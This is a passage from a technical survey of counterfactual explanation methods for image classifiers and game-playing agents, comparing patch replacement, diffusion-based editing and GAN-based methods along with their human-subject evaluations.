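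Two features of their tests also make the scores harder to interpret. First, they gave the segmentation program the dataset's keypoints as hints about where the animal was, which gave the method some indirect help on scores based on those keypoints. Second, strict filtering leaves some photographs with no counterfactual. When they kept only the cells that made up the first tenth of the weight, successful explanations fell from 4,407 to 2,413. Their chosen setting, one half, avoided this loss when they tested it on its own.

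### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Three groups have tested whether the explanations help people learn about birds. In Goyal and colleagues' study, each session covered two species, labelled Alpha and Bravo. Participants classified nine training photographs with an example of each species beside them, and then five test photographs from memory. After a mistake in training, participants in one condition were told only that they were wrong. In another, they also saw a saliency map made with Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method, and in a third they saw the counterfactual regions in a pair of photographs.

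Accuracy on the test photographs was 71.09% with no explanation, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with counterfactuals. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning who did an average of 6.2 sessions each, giving about 800 test answers in total. If these were spread evenly over the three conditions, counterfactuals led Grad-CAM by about a dozen answers. The researchers report that counterfactuals beat no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, short of the usual 95%. They beat Grad-CAM at only 51%, which means that if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about half the time. Another nine people, with no knowledge of machine learning, also did better with counterfactuals, scoring 72.4% compared with 61.7% without explanations, but this is a very small sample.

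Another problem, which Wang and Vasconcelos noticed, was that participants could see the whole of each photograph, so they might have learned from parts of the bird that the explanation had not marked. In their own study, they darkened everything outside the marked regions. After ten training pairs, people who saw SCOUT's regions scored 95%, compared with 60% for a control group that saw randomly chosen regions and 77% for one that saw the entire photographs. The last comparison is the most useful, because it suggests that being told where to look helped more than seeing everything. But the study used only one pair of species, the Hooded Warbler and the Kentucky Warbler, and a method could do well on one pair by luck.

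Vandenhende and colleagues recruited 25 paid online participants for a study covering 155 pairs of species. They blurred everything outside the marked regions and replaced the species names with letters, since a name like Red-headed Woodpecker reveals the answer. Participants studied ten pairs of training photographs and then classified ten test photographs. To keep the comparison fair, all three methods used the same photographs, the same network and one distractor image, and participants saw only the first edit.

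With randomly chosen training photographs, people scored 80.5% after seeing the new method's explanations, 77.4% after SCOUT's and 76.7% after those from Goyal and colleagues' search. When the researchers repeated the test with photographs on which their method had the biggest lead in Same-KP, the scores were 82.1%, 62.8% and 64.3%, in the same order.

The 3.8-point gap on random photographs is the relevant one for judging which method teaches better. The gap of nearly 18 points in the second test doesn't measure this, because the researchers chose photographs on which the older methods did badly. Choosing photographs on which the new method did badly could have favoured the older methods. Most of the widening came from the older search, whose score fell by 12.4 points between the two tests, while the new method's score rose by 1.6.

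The second test makes it likely that explanations with mismatched parts, such as a head paired with a wing, teach people less than explanations with matching parts. The photographs themselves were not unusually hard, since people who saw the new method's explanations did about as well as before. The study compared only the three methods, so neither test shows how people would have done with whole photographs and no explanation. Zhang and colleagues did not test WSAE-Net on people.

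### Learning about birds and learning about the model

The teaching studies measure whether people can name the right species, but explanations of a classifier are supposed to show how the classifier works. If a classifier told two species apart by the branches they perch on, a faithful explanation would outline the branches, and people who learned from it would do badly on birds photographed elsewhere. The explanation would get a low score for teaching even though it had exposed a serious fault. The bird classifiers in these studies are right about 80% of the time, so someone who learns the birds can usually predict the classifier's answer too. A better test of understanding would ask people to predict the classifier's mistakes.

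The same difficulty affects Same-KP. When Goyal and colleagues' search replaced a head with legs, those legs in that position may really have raised the network's probability for the other species. Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations remain faithful because the second network has no influence on the classifier's predictions. This is partly right, since the edits they show do change the class, but the second network influences which edits people see and favours those that make sense to a person. WSAE-Net goes further by ruling out the background, so it could never outline the branch.

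Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactual changes to handwritten digits and simple drawings. People kept the changes small in meaning rather than in pixels, and their changes brought the image close to a typical member of the new class. This suggests that people find explanations of this kind natural, which is a good reason to want edits that make sense to them, but a network may well draw its distinctions differently.

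People can also learn from explanations that use nothing from the network except the labels it assigns. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) describes each image as a graph of objects and relations, such as a man on a bike wearing a helmet. To explain a classification, the method finds an image in another class whose graph takes the fewest changes to reach. In a survey, participants preferred these explanations to Vandenhende and colleagues' in most cases and learned to classify images from them, even when they saw only the graphs and the list of changes. The researchers take this as a sign that participants understood the classifier's reasoning. But participants could equally have learned how the classes differ, in which case success at teaching would be weak evidence that a patch edit reveals how the network decides.

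In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) directly tested how well people understood a model. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, colour and the shape of the body blocks also partly predicted which animal was shown. Because the researchers could change one attribute at a time, they could tell which attributes the trained network used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions and changing the colour flipped 7.1%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, in no consistent direction.

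Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw rows of counterfactual pictures in which an animal gradually turned into the other kind. Another saw only a grid of 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by how the network had classified them. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, recruited 240 people and kept 192 after excluding those who misunderstood the task. The counterfactual group got 84.5% of the answers right and the grid group 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

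The results varied by attribute. With counterfactuals, 82.3% of people correctly judged colour relevant, compared with 59.2% of those with the grid. But only 79.0% of the counterfactual group correctly judged the background irrelevant, compared with 95.8% of the grid group. The counterfactual pictures changed the background very slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who reported noticing this concluded that it mattered. An edit can therefore mislead people by including a change that was not needed to alter the prediction. The pictures came from a network that turns an altered feature vector back into a whole image, so the result does not apply directly to patch replacement. However, patch replacement could cause a similar problem, because each patch in a feature map also brings along everything else in its cell.

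A third group in the same study saw highlighted regions that corresponded to concepts inside the network, and got only 32.2% right, worse than guessing. One participant complained that when the whole animal was highlighted, the reason could be its colour, its shape or its rotation. Outlined patches are similarly ambiguous. If an explanation pairs a striped brown wing with a plain grey one, the network might be responding to the stripes or to the colour. *V-CECE* (2025) raises the same problem with edits made by an image generator. If the generator adds a blob that looks like a bus and the class changes, the classifier may have recognised a bus or merely reacted to different pixels.

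Vandenhende and colleagues tried to settle such cases by naming the attribute that contributed most to the change, such as the wing pattern. In 74.5% of cases, the attribute they named really distinguishes the two species, compared with 67.0% when they started from Goyal and colleagues' edits and 46.7% when they started from SCOUT's regions. But here too they judged correctness by a list of how the birds differ, and a network could rely on something that is not on the list.

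## When does a small edit explain a classifier, and when does it merely fool it?

A network may also rely on patterns that people can't see, and then the smallest edit that changes its answer may be invisible. Such an edit can produce an adversarial example, an input that looks ordinary to people but that a model gets wrong, usually because someone altered it for that purpose. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) mentions a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. People wouldn't accept faint noise as the reason a picture shows a turtle rather than a rifle. Yet attackers and researchers seeking explanations are often both looking for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's answer.

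### The same objective

Counterfactual explanation methods and adversarial attacks both look for an input x′ that is as close as possible to x but gets a different output, as in the formula from the loan example. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) calls the two problems formally equivalent. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares popular methods from both fields, identifies conditions under which they are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

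A made-up linear classifier shows why the smallest edit that flips the class is often invisible in a photograph. The classifier takes the 150,528 numbers of a colour image, each between 0 and 1, and gives each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The weighted sum starts at −5, and the class flips when it rises above zero. Changing every number by slightly more than 0.0033, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, is enough to flip it. So is changing only the 3,000 numbers that make up the beak by about 0.167 each, or 43 brightness levels. The straight-line distance is 1.29 for the invisible edit and 9.13 for the visible one, so a search for the smallest change picks the invisible edit. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, it is 500 for both edits.

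Researchers disagree about why real networks behave like this. Freiesleben describes several accounts. In one, the cause is this kind of near-linear behaviour. In another, adversarial examples lie just outside the range of realistic data, where the network has had no training. In a third, networks learn real patterns in the data that predict the class well but that people don't use. If the third account is right, an invisible edit can accurately describe what the network responds to and still be uninformative to a person.

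### Proposals for telling them apart

Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial examples use a poor measure of distance and describe impossible worlds. Browne and Swift reply that a poor distance still yields a counterfactual, only a less relevant one, and that attacks work on real physical objects. They think the difference is whether the changed inputs mean something to a person, as income and savings do and a single pixel value doesn't. Verma and colleagues instead point to the aims, since attackers want a change nobody notices, while people who want an explanation need a short list of changes.

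Freiesleben finds neither proposal sufficient, because aims vary from user to user and attacks also exist for inputs with clear meanings. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by claiming to own two more pets than she has. Freiesleben's criterion is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. One could explain why it reads an image as a 3 by finding the most similar image that it reads as a 9, and that image would really be a 9. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, that a counterfactual must be the closest input that changes the classification, while an adversarial example can be a little farther away.

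An edit can be defined as adversarial when the classifier's new label is wrong, but this definition doesn't separate edits that inform people from edits that don't. Suppose a network labels a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, and an invisible change to a few pixels switches the label to "helicopter". The new label is correct, so the edited drawing is not adversarial, but nobody has learned why the network made the mistake. The definition also requires a true label to compare with the network's output, and an edited feature map may not have one.

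### The edited map and the picture shown to the reader

Patch replacement cannot spread faint noise over a photograph, because every vector it inserts comes from another real photograph. But the edited map may still match no image. In a toy network with three pixels and two cells, the first cell adds the left and middle pixels, and the second adds the middle and right pixels. An all-black query (0, 0, 0) gives the map (0, 0), and an all-white distractor (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2). Replacing the query's first cell with the distractor's gives (2, 0). No image has this map, because the 2 requires a white middle pixel and the 0 requires a black one.

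Cells in real networks overlap far more than this. After a replacement, one cell may represent a cormorant in a region where its neighbours still represent an auklet. The decision layers were never trained on such maps, so their response may be erratic. The search may favour erratic responses, because it keeps whichever replacement raises the target class most. Some of the head-for-legs swaps may have arisen this way, though we can't confirm it from the edit alone.

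The reader sees only the outlined regions, not the edited map. For handwritten digits, Goyal and colleagues also generate a composite picture, which they call an "imagination" of how the edited image would look. In the toy network, pasting the distractor's left and middle pixels into the query gives the image (1, 1, 0), whose map is (2, 1), but the search evaluated the map (2, 0). The class might flip for one map and not the other.

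Goyal and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful by design, unlike explanations written in words by a separately trained model, which may give reasons unrelated to the classifier. This is an advantage, because the decision layers do assign the target class to the edited feature map. But the claim covers only those layers, and the feature extractor may never produce such a map, so the whole network might not classify a real auklet with a cormorant's beak as a cormorant. Running the whole network on a picture of an auklet with the beak pasted in would be a more direct test, although the hard edges of the pasted patch could also affect the result.

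### Searching among realistic images

A generative model, which has learned what real images look like, can also produce the whole edited image. This keeps the search on or near the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible images that contains realistic ones.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, do this for handwritten digits with an autoencoder, which compresses each image into 64 numbers and rebuilds it from them. Their method changes the 64 numbers rather than the pixels. If z is the compressed image, G the part that rebuilds it and f the classifier's score for the target class, each step is

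z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

where η is the step size. The researchers describe the result as, in essence, an adversarial example on the data manifold. In one case, a classifier had read a 6 as a 0 and gave the correct class a probability of 0.15. After 1,000 steps, which lengthened the stroke at the top left, the probability was 0.70. However, it had already risen to 0.27 when the autoencoder rebuilt the digit without any edit, so the generator itself caused part of the change.

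### DiME, step by step

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. For an image x, the noisy version at step t is

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. To go back one step, a network predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ from z_t, and the program draws a slightly cleaner image from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

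*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which uses the classifier being explained to guide the diffusion process.

1. Add noise to the query image up to step 60 of a 200-step schedule. This destroys fine detail but keeps the coarse layout.
2. Make a clean estimate of the image. At the start this is the query itself, and later it comes from running the ordinary denoising process to the end.
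3. Run the classifier on the clean estimate and compute the gradient of a loss, λ_c·L_class + λ_p·L_perc. The first term is low when the classifier favours the target class, and the second is low when the estimate looks like the query. A small extra term penalises differences in pixels.
4. Divide the gradient by √α_t to apply it to the noisy image, and take one denoising step with the mean shifted from μ to μ − Σ∇L.
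5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. If the classifier still doesn't predict the target, raise λ_c from 8 to 10, and then to 15, and start again.

The clean estimate is necessary because the classifier learned from clean images. When the researchers applied the classifier directly to the noisy image, only 19.7% of the results changed class, compared with 97.9% for the full method and 8.6% with no steering. The clean estimate also makes DiME slow. Denoising from 60 steps, then 59, and so on down to 1 takes 1,830 runs of the diffusion network, consistent with the roughly 1,800 per explanation that the researchers report.

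In tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, DiME flipped 97.6% of a classifier's predictions about whether a person was smiling and 98.9% of its predictions about whether a person was young. DiME sometimes distorted pendants and hands.

Jeanneret and colleagues also question a common measure of closeness, the number of facial attributes that change. Many attributes in CelebA are correlated with smiling. If a classifier has learned to use one of them, a good explanation should change it along with the mouth, but the extra change would worsen the explanation's score. DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average and an older method changed 4.63. But when the researchers measured how well the changes matched the correlations in the data, the two methods scored almost the same, with errors of 2.30 and 2.36. This measure is also imperfect, because the classifier may not use every correlation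 in the data.

### MaskDiME and FiRe

MaskDiME, which Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, published in February, replaces the repeated denoising with a single calculation. The network predicts the noise in z_t, and rearranging the noise formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. On its own, this shortcut works badly, and only 55.2% of smile predictions flipped. Making the gradient eight times stronger raised this to 100% but left visible artefacts.

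Masks solved most of that problem. At every step, MaskDiME finds the 5% of pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest and allows changes to the noisy image only there. A smaller mask, covering the half of those pixels with the largest gradients, limits changes to the estimate of the clean image. MaskDiME widens both masks slightly and takes everything outside them from the original photograph. The edit can follow the mouth as its shape changes because the masks are updated at every step, and the generator is less able to alter the hair or background.

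*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) works at a single noise level instead of moving through several. It mixes 60% of the image with 40% noise and makes up to 15 corrections at that level. A different generator predicts the clean image in one pass. Pixels that enter the mask stay editable, so later corrections can build on earlier ones. The process ends as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

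The table compares the three methods on the smile task. Face similarity, computed with a face-recognition network, measures how closely the person after the edit resembles the person before it, with a maximum of 1. FID measures how far the statistics of the edited images are from those of real images, so lower is better. Split FID compares the edited images with photographs other than their originals.

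| | DiME | MaskDiME | FiRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions flipped | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Face similarity | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Attributes changed | 3.72 | 2.78 | 1.71 |
| FID | 3.17 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Split FID | 4.89 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| Time, relative to MaskDiME | over 30 | 1 | about 1/3 |

FiRe produced 1,000 explanations in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. But it needs a new generator for each dataset, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. The FID row probably overstates the improvement in realism, because an image that is mostly untouched scores well automatically. Split FID reduces this bias, and the gap between DiME and the newer methods is much narrower on that metric.

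DiME and MaskDiME differ most in practice on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For three pairs of similar classes, such as cougar and cheetah, DiME flipped no predictions, while MaskDiME flipped at least 99.7%.

FiRe's stopping rule brings it closest to a minimum edit. When Zeng and colleagues removed the rule in a test on higher-resolution faces, the number of changed attributes rose from 1.22 to 1.42. Even so, FiRe doesn't search for the smallest edit. With two classes, the prediction flips at a probability of 0.5, but FiRe is designed to continue to 0.85.

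None of these figures measures whether a person would agree with the new label or which of the visible changes mattered to the classifier. If the classifier reports a smile on a face that people see as serious, the edit counts as a success in the first row, although it is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's criterion. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, raise a related objection to DVCE, a diffusion method that also uses a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. When the two classifiers favor very different edits, DVCE mainly follows the second, so people may credit the first with knowledge it doesn't have. DiME, MaskDiME and FiRe use only the classifier under study, but their generators also influence the edits. A generator trained on many smiling faces may narrow the eyes when it widens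 the mouth, whether or not the classifier uses the eyes.

### The edits people make

Delaney and colleagues compared the edits that algorithms and people make for the same mistakes. They gave 42 computer-science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The students saw the wrong and right labels, and used a digital pen and eraser to change the image so that the network would label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes. Five more people did the same task with 30 simple drawings, without that instruction.

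Four algorithms edited the same images. One was Wachter and colleagues' search, and the other three added a way to keep the result realistic, such as an autoencoder. The researchers averaged the human versions of each image. They measured how far each edit was from the original, how confident the network was in the new label, and how closely the result resembled typical members of the new class.

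On the digits, people made significantly larger changes than three of the algorithms. Even the students who had been asked for the smallest change did so, although their edits were smaller than the other group's. Averaging can't explain the gap, since it can only make the human edits look smaller than they typically were. The fourth algorithm, Revise, made changes about as large as people's or larger, depending on the distance measure.

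The network's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 for the human edits and at most 0.66 for any algorithm. Revise scored only 0.33, so large edits are not enough. Human edits also came closest to typical examples of the new class, but Revise did better, for both digits and drawings, on a measure of how well an image fits in among its nearest neighbours in the data. In one case, the network had labelled a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms that found an answer made imperceptible changes to a few pixels.

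The comparison was slightly uneven because a pen and eraser can't produce faint changes across a whole image, so the students could hardly have drawn an adversarial example. They also saw only the network's wrong label, while an algorithm can check the network's output at every step and stop as soon as the label changes. The students may therefore have drawn more than necessary to be safe. The study is good evidence about how people explain a mistake to a program, but it didn't test whether rotor blades help anyone understand the network better than a smaller visible edit would.

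### What the minimum should count

People keep their own edits small in meaning rather than in pixels, so we should measure an edit meant to inform them by the number of changes a person can see and name, such as a rotor blade or a differently shaped beak. The simpler measures are inadequate because pixel distance favours invisible noise, and the number of changed cells can be the same whether one beak replaces another or legs replace a head.

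Counting visible changes is only useful if the classifier responds to them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) calls for people to be able to inspect which concepts changed the model's answer. One way to identify them would be to undo each visible change in turn and rerun the whole classifier. Suppose an edit adds a smile to a face and narrows the eyes. If the new label remains when the eyes are restored, the eyes don't belong in the explanation.

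Even a well-tested visible edit may be an incomplete explanation, because a search limited to meaningful changes can't show whether the network also responds to patterns people can't see. It would therefore make sense to run an ordinary pixel search as well. If faint noise also flips the label, adding the rotor blades is one change that would have corrected the mistake, but their absence doesn't fully explain it.

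## Can the same idea explain a single action of an agent?

The same idea can explain a single action if actions take the place of classes. When a policy chooses action a in state s, the smallest edit to s that makes it choose a′ instead produces a new state s′, which Olson and colleagues call a counterfactual state. They produced such states for agents that play Atari games, a common test for reinforcement learning. In Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of each cube it lands on. One counterfactual state shows that the agent would have jumped up and left if the cube up and to the right had already changed colour. The researchers imagine someone replaying a game before an agent goes into use, stopping at important frames to ask for such explanations.

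### Why not swap patches?

Their agent receives four frames of the game at a time, each reduced to 80 × 80 grey pixels. Four convolutional layers turn the frames into a 5 × 5 feature map with 32 numbers per cell. Another layer turns the map into a vector z of 256 numbers, and the last layer turns z into a probability for each action. If A stands for everything up to z and π for the last layer, the whole policy is π(A(s)).

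Goyal and colleagues' search could run on this network with very little computation. With 25 cells, the first round tries 625 pairs, and running the remaining layers on all of them takes about 0.13 billion multiply-add operations, compared with 319 billion for the first round on VGG-16.

In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) object that replacing regions of an Atari screen gives unrealistic results, because a simple replacement easily breaks the rules of the game. In Space Invaders, copying a cell that contains the player's ship could put two ships on the screen, although the game only ever has one. Their wording suggests that they tried the method, but they give no pictures or figures for it.

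A patch search doesn't need to produce an image, so it could still find a replacement that changes the action. But the network was never trained on a map with two ships, and its response to one may be erratic, as with the auklet that has a cormorant's beak. Generating the whole screen reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One of Olson and colleagues' counterfactual states for the game Seaquest shows two submarines, though no training frame contained two.

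They also tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for features that are missing from an input and would change the output if they were present. With single pixels as the features, a long search for good settings produced only states that were identical to the original or full of speckles, which the researchers call "snow".

### Separating the action from the rest of the screen

Olson and colleagues therefore train a generator to draw the screen from the action probabilities and a description of everything on the screen that has no bearing on the action. To get a counterfactual state, they keep the description, change the probabilities and have the generator redraw the screen.

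An encoder E compresses the frame into the 16 numbers of the description, E(s), and the generator G learns to rebuild the frame from E(s) and the action probabilities π(A(s)). G ignores the probabilities if it is trained only to rebuild frames, because E(s) can hold everything it needs. The researchers add a third network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict the action probabilities from E(s). They train the encoder to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible. This removes information about the action from E(s), so G has to get it from the probabilities.

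A weight, λ, controls how strongly training penalises information about the action in E(s). A low λ leaves the counterfactual state almost the same as the original, and a very high λ distorts the screen. The researchers set λ to 50 for most agents and to 100 for one whose changes would otherwise have been hard to see. The size of the visible edit therefore depends partly on the agent and partly on a value the researchers chose by eye.

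Small objects are another difficulty, because a bullet covers so few pixels that losing it hardly affects the average error. To stop the background from dominating, training ignores any pixel already within two brightness levels of the right value, but bullets still disappear occasionally.

### Searching for new action probabilities

Olson and colleagues look for a nearby internal vector from which the agent would choose a′, and use the probabilities that go with it. Setting the probability of a′ to 1 would be simpler, but the agent may never produce such a list of probabilities, and G can generate poor images from unfamiliar lists.

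Searching over z directly could lead to vectors that no real frame produces. They therefore train a Wasserstein autoencoder. Its encoder E_w compresses z into 128 numbers, and its decoder D_w turns them back into z. Training also pushes the compressed vectors towards a simple, known distribution, which leaves fewer gaps between realistic ones. An agent that acted on the rebuilt vectors got the same average score as the original, so the compression seems to lose little that matters for playing.

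The problem is then to

minimise ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² over z_w, subject to a′ = argmax π(D_w(z_w))

where z_w is a compressed vector. As Wachter and colleagues did, they replace the constraint with an extra term and use gradient descent:

z_w* = argmin ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

Here π(D_w(z_w), a′) is the probability of a′. The new screen is

s′ = G(E(s), π(D_w(z_w*)))

The extra term changes which answer is best. Raising the probability of a′ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the term from −0.69 to −2.30, which offsets an increase of up to 1.61 in squared distance. The encoder gives every compressed vector a length of 1, so the squared distance between two encoded states is at most 4, and 1.61 is a large part of that. The search can therefore continue well beyond the point where the action changes. It can also stop before the action changes, because raising the probability from 0.1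 to 0.5 offsets only 0.59.

The agent prefers a′ when it acts on D_w(z_w*), the vector obtained from the search, but nothing in the training checks that it would also choose a′ if its input were s′, the picture that people see. Similarly, patch replacement tests the classifier on an edited feature map, not on a picture with the patches pasted in.

### Do the screens look real?

Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten screens came from the game, ten were counterfactual states from the full method, and ten came from a reduced version that had only a generator and generated the screen from z. The average rating was 4.97 for the game screens, 4.00 for the counterfactual states and 1.93 for the reduced version.

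The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the counterfactual states and the real screens. This doesn't show that the two are equally convincing, and a gap of almost one point on a six-point scale is considerable. The reduced version's low score is better evidence, because it shows that the additional networks made a large difference.

In their 2019 paper, Olson and colleagues also asked people to rate their understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The rating went up for 15 people, down for 8 and stayed the same for 7. People can misjudge their own understanding, so the later study gave participants a task with a right answer.

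### Finding the agent that cannot see its own ship

The task was to say which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The researchers had trained the faulty one with the part of the screen that contains the player's ship covered. They had considered other faults, but most were too easy to spot. An agent that received only half the screen stayed in that half, and one trained with the bullets removed from its input spent most of the game under the barriers. The agent trained with its ship hidden scored almost as well as the normal one after 160 million training steps.

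Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied ten explanations for each agent in random order and ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Each explanation showed the original screen, the changed screen and a version with the differences highlighted. Finally, they saw a chart of their answers and said again which agent they thought was faulty.

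Half the participants saw generated counterfactual states. The other half saw real frames, which the researchers retrieved from a record of 25 million by finding the closest z at which the agent had taken a different action.

| Answer | Generated: before | Generated: after | Retrieved: before | Retrieved: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
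| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Nobody in the first group could name the specific fault from the videos, but 60% could after seeing the generated states. With retrieved frames, only 17% could, little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. The fall from 19 to 14 correct answers may be due to chance. The number of wrong answers didn't change, so retrieved frames seem to have made people less sure rather than misled them.

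The generated states changed other objects but never moved the faulty agent's ship. Participants could therefore find the fault by noticing what stayed the same across ten examples, without working out why the agent had chosen any particular action. The chart made this easier, and some participants said it had influenced them most. The study is good evidence that a set of counterfactual states can reveal an object that an agent ignores, but weaker evidence that a single state explains a single action.

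### Retrieved frames and distractor images

A retrieved frame is like one of Goyal and colleagues' distractor images, except that people see the whole frame. Showing the whole frame corresponds to copying every cell, which is the largest edit the patch problem allows.

Even among 25 million frames, the nearest one could have many more enemies than the original, or come from a game that had just restarted. For the faulty agent, the ship was often in a different place, which hid the fault people were looking for. Two moments of play usually differ in many ways unrelated to the agent's choice, and a patch search is meant to leave those differences out.

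In this study, slightly unrealistic screens that stayed close to the original helped people more than perfectly realistic screens that were less close to it. This supports looking for small edits, but not patch replacement in particular, because no participants saw swapped patches.

### Treating actions as kinds of image

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method based on image translation, which can turn a picture of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background alone. The method treats states in which the agent moves left as one kind of image and states in which it moves right as another, and trains a generator to turn one kind into the other.

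They adapt StarGAN, a translation program that handles more than two kinds of image. Its generator takes a screen s and a requested action a′, and draws G(s, a′). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real screens from generated ones and to guess which action the agent takes in each. Training rewards the generator for three things:

- the discriminator takes the new screen for a real one
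- the discriminator guesses that the agent would choose a′
- translating the new screen back to the original action restores the original screen, so that ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ is small

The last condition discourages unnecessary changes, because anything the generator erases has to be restored. It doesn't directly measure the size of the edit.

The method needs only a record of states and actions, so it works with any agent. Agents tend to repeat the same few routes and favour some actions, so the researchers remove duplicates and include each action equally often. They also discard moves made at random. Without these steps, the share of screens that produced the requested action fell from 59% to 45% for one agent that plays Ms Pac-Man.

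Huber and colleagues compared their method, GANterfactual-RL, with Olson and colleagues' method on three Ms Pac-Man agents, each trained with different rewards, and on the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study. In each cell, the figure for GANterfactual-RL comes first.

| Agent | Requested action produced | Pixel values left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man, normal rewards | 59%, 28% | 73%, 33% |
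| Ms Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49%, 20% | 70%, 32% |
| Ms Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46%, 20% | 45%, 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70%, 18% | 97%, 89% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53%, 17% | 96%, 94% |

The Ms Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six. If the requests were spread evenly over the actions, screens unrelated to the request would produce the requested action about 20% of the time in Ms Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders. In four of the five rows, the older method did no better than this or only slightly better.

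The last two rows concern the agents that 27 of 30 people told apart. If the figures are right, most of the screens those people studied may not have been counterfactual states, because the agent would not have taken the stated action. They could still tell the agents apart, since they only needed to notice that the ship never moved.

A weakness in the test may have lowered the scores of both methods. These agents receive four frames so that they can detect movement, but each method generates only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times, so the agent received a scene in which nothing moves.

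GANterfactual-RL also fails in 30% to 54% of cases. One likely reason is that its generator is trained to satisfy the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action, and the agent itself is not used during training.

### Understanding an agent and choosing between agents

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people understand what an agent is trying to achieve. Participants looked at five important moments from each Ms Pac-Man agent's play and named up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only the moments and the agent's moves. The other groups could also drag a slider to turn each screen into a counterfactual state made by one of the two methods.

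Participants got one point for each agent whose main object they identified without naming a wrong one. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. Participants scored significantly higher with GANterfactual-RL than in either of the other conditions.

Unequal exclusions may have exaggerated GANterfactual-RL's lead. Each group began with 30 people, and the researchers removed those who gave nonsensical answers, finished far too quickly or never looked at a counterfactual. The last rule couldn't apply to the group that was shown no counterfactuals. That group lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven and so may have ended up with more attentive participants.

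People then chose which agent should play for them, once to score more points and once to survive longer. The counterfactual states made no significant difference in this task. Choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. The agent rewarded for surviving lasted about nine times as long as the one with normal rewards but scored less than half as many points, although many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

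The counterfactuals did not make people like the explanations more, either. For the first task, satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.77 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with those from the older method. Satisfaction with GANterfactual-RL was no higher than without counterfactuals. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated screens.

### Limiting the edit with a saliency map

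Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, start from a saliency map m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Their generator receives the map along with the game frames and the requested action, and training penalises changes to pixels that had little influence. The penalty is

‖(s − s′) ∘ (1 − m)‖₁

where ∘ multiplies matching pixels. Changing a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty if its saliency is 0.9, and 0.45 if its saliency is 0.1.

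SAFE-RL differs from GANterfactual-RL in two other ways. It generates all four frames the agent receives, so the edited scene can include movement. It also passes the new frames to the agent during training and rewards the generator when the agent chooses a′, so training uses the agent's actual choices instead of a guess about them. However, SAFE-RL needs access to the agent's weights, and GANterfactual-RL doesn't.

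The researchers tested the methods on two simplified driving simulations and three Atari games, with three agents for each. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that produced the requested action, followed by the share of pixels that changed, both averaged over the three agents.

| Task | Olson and colleagues | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
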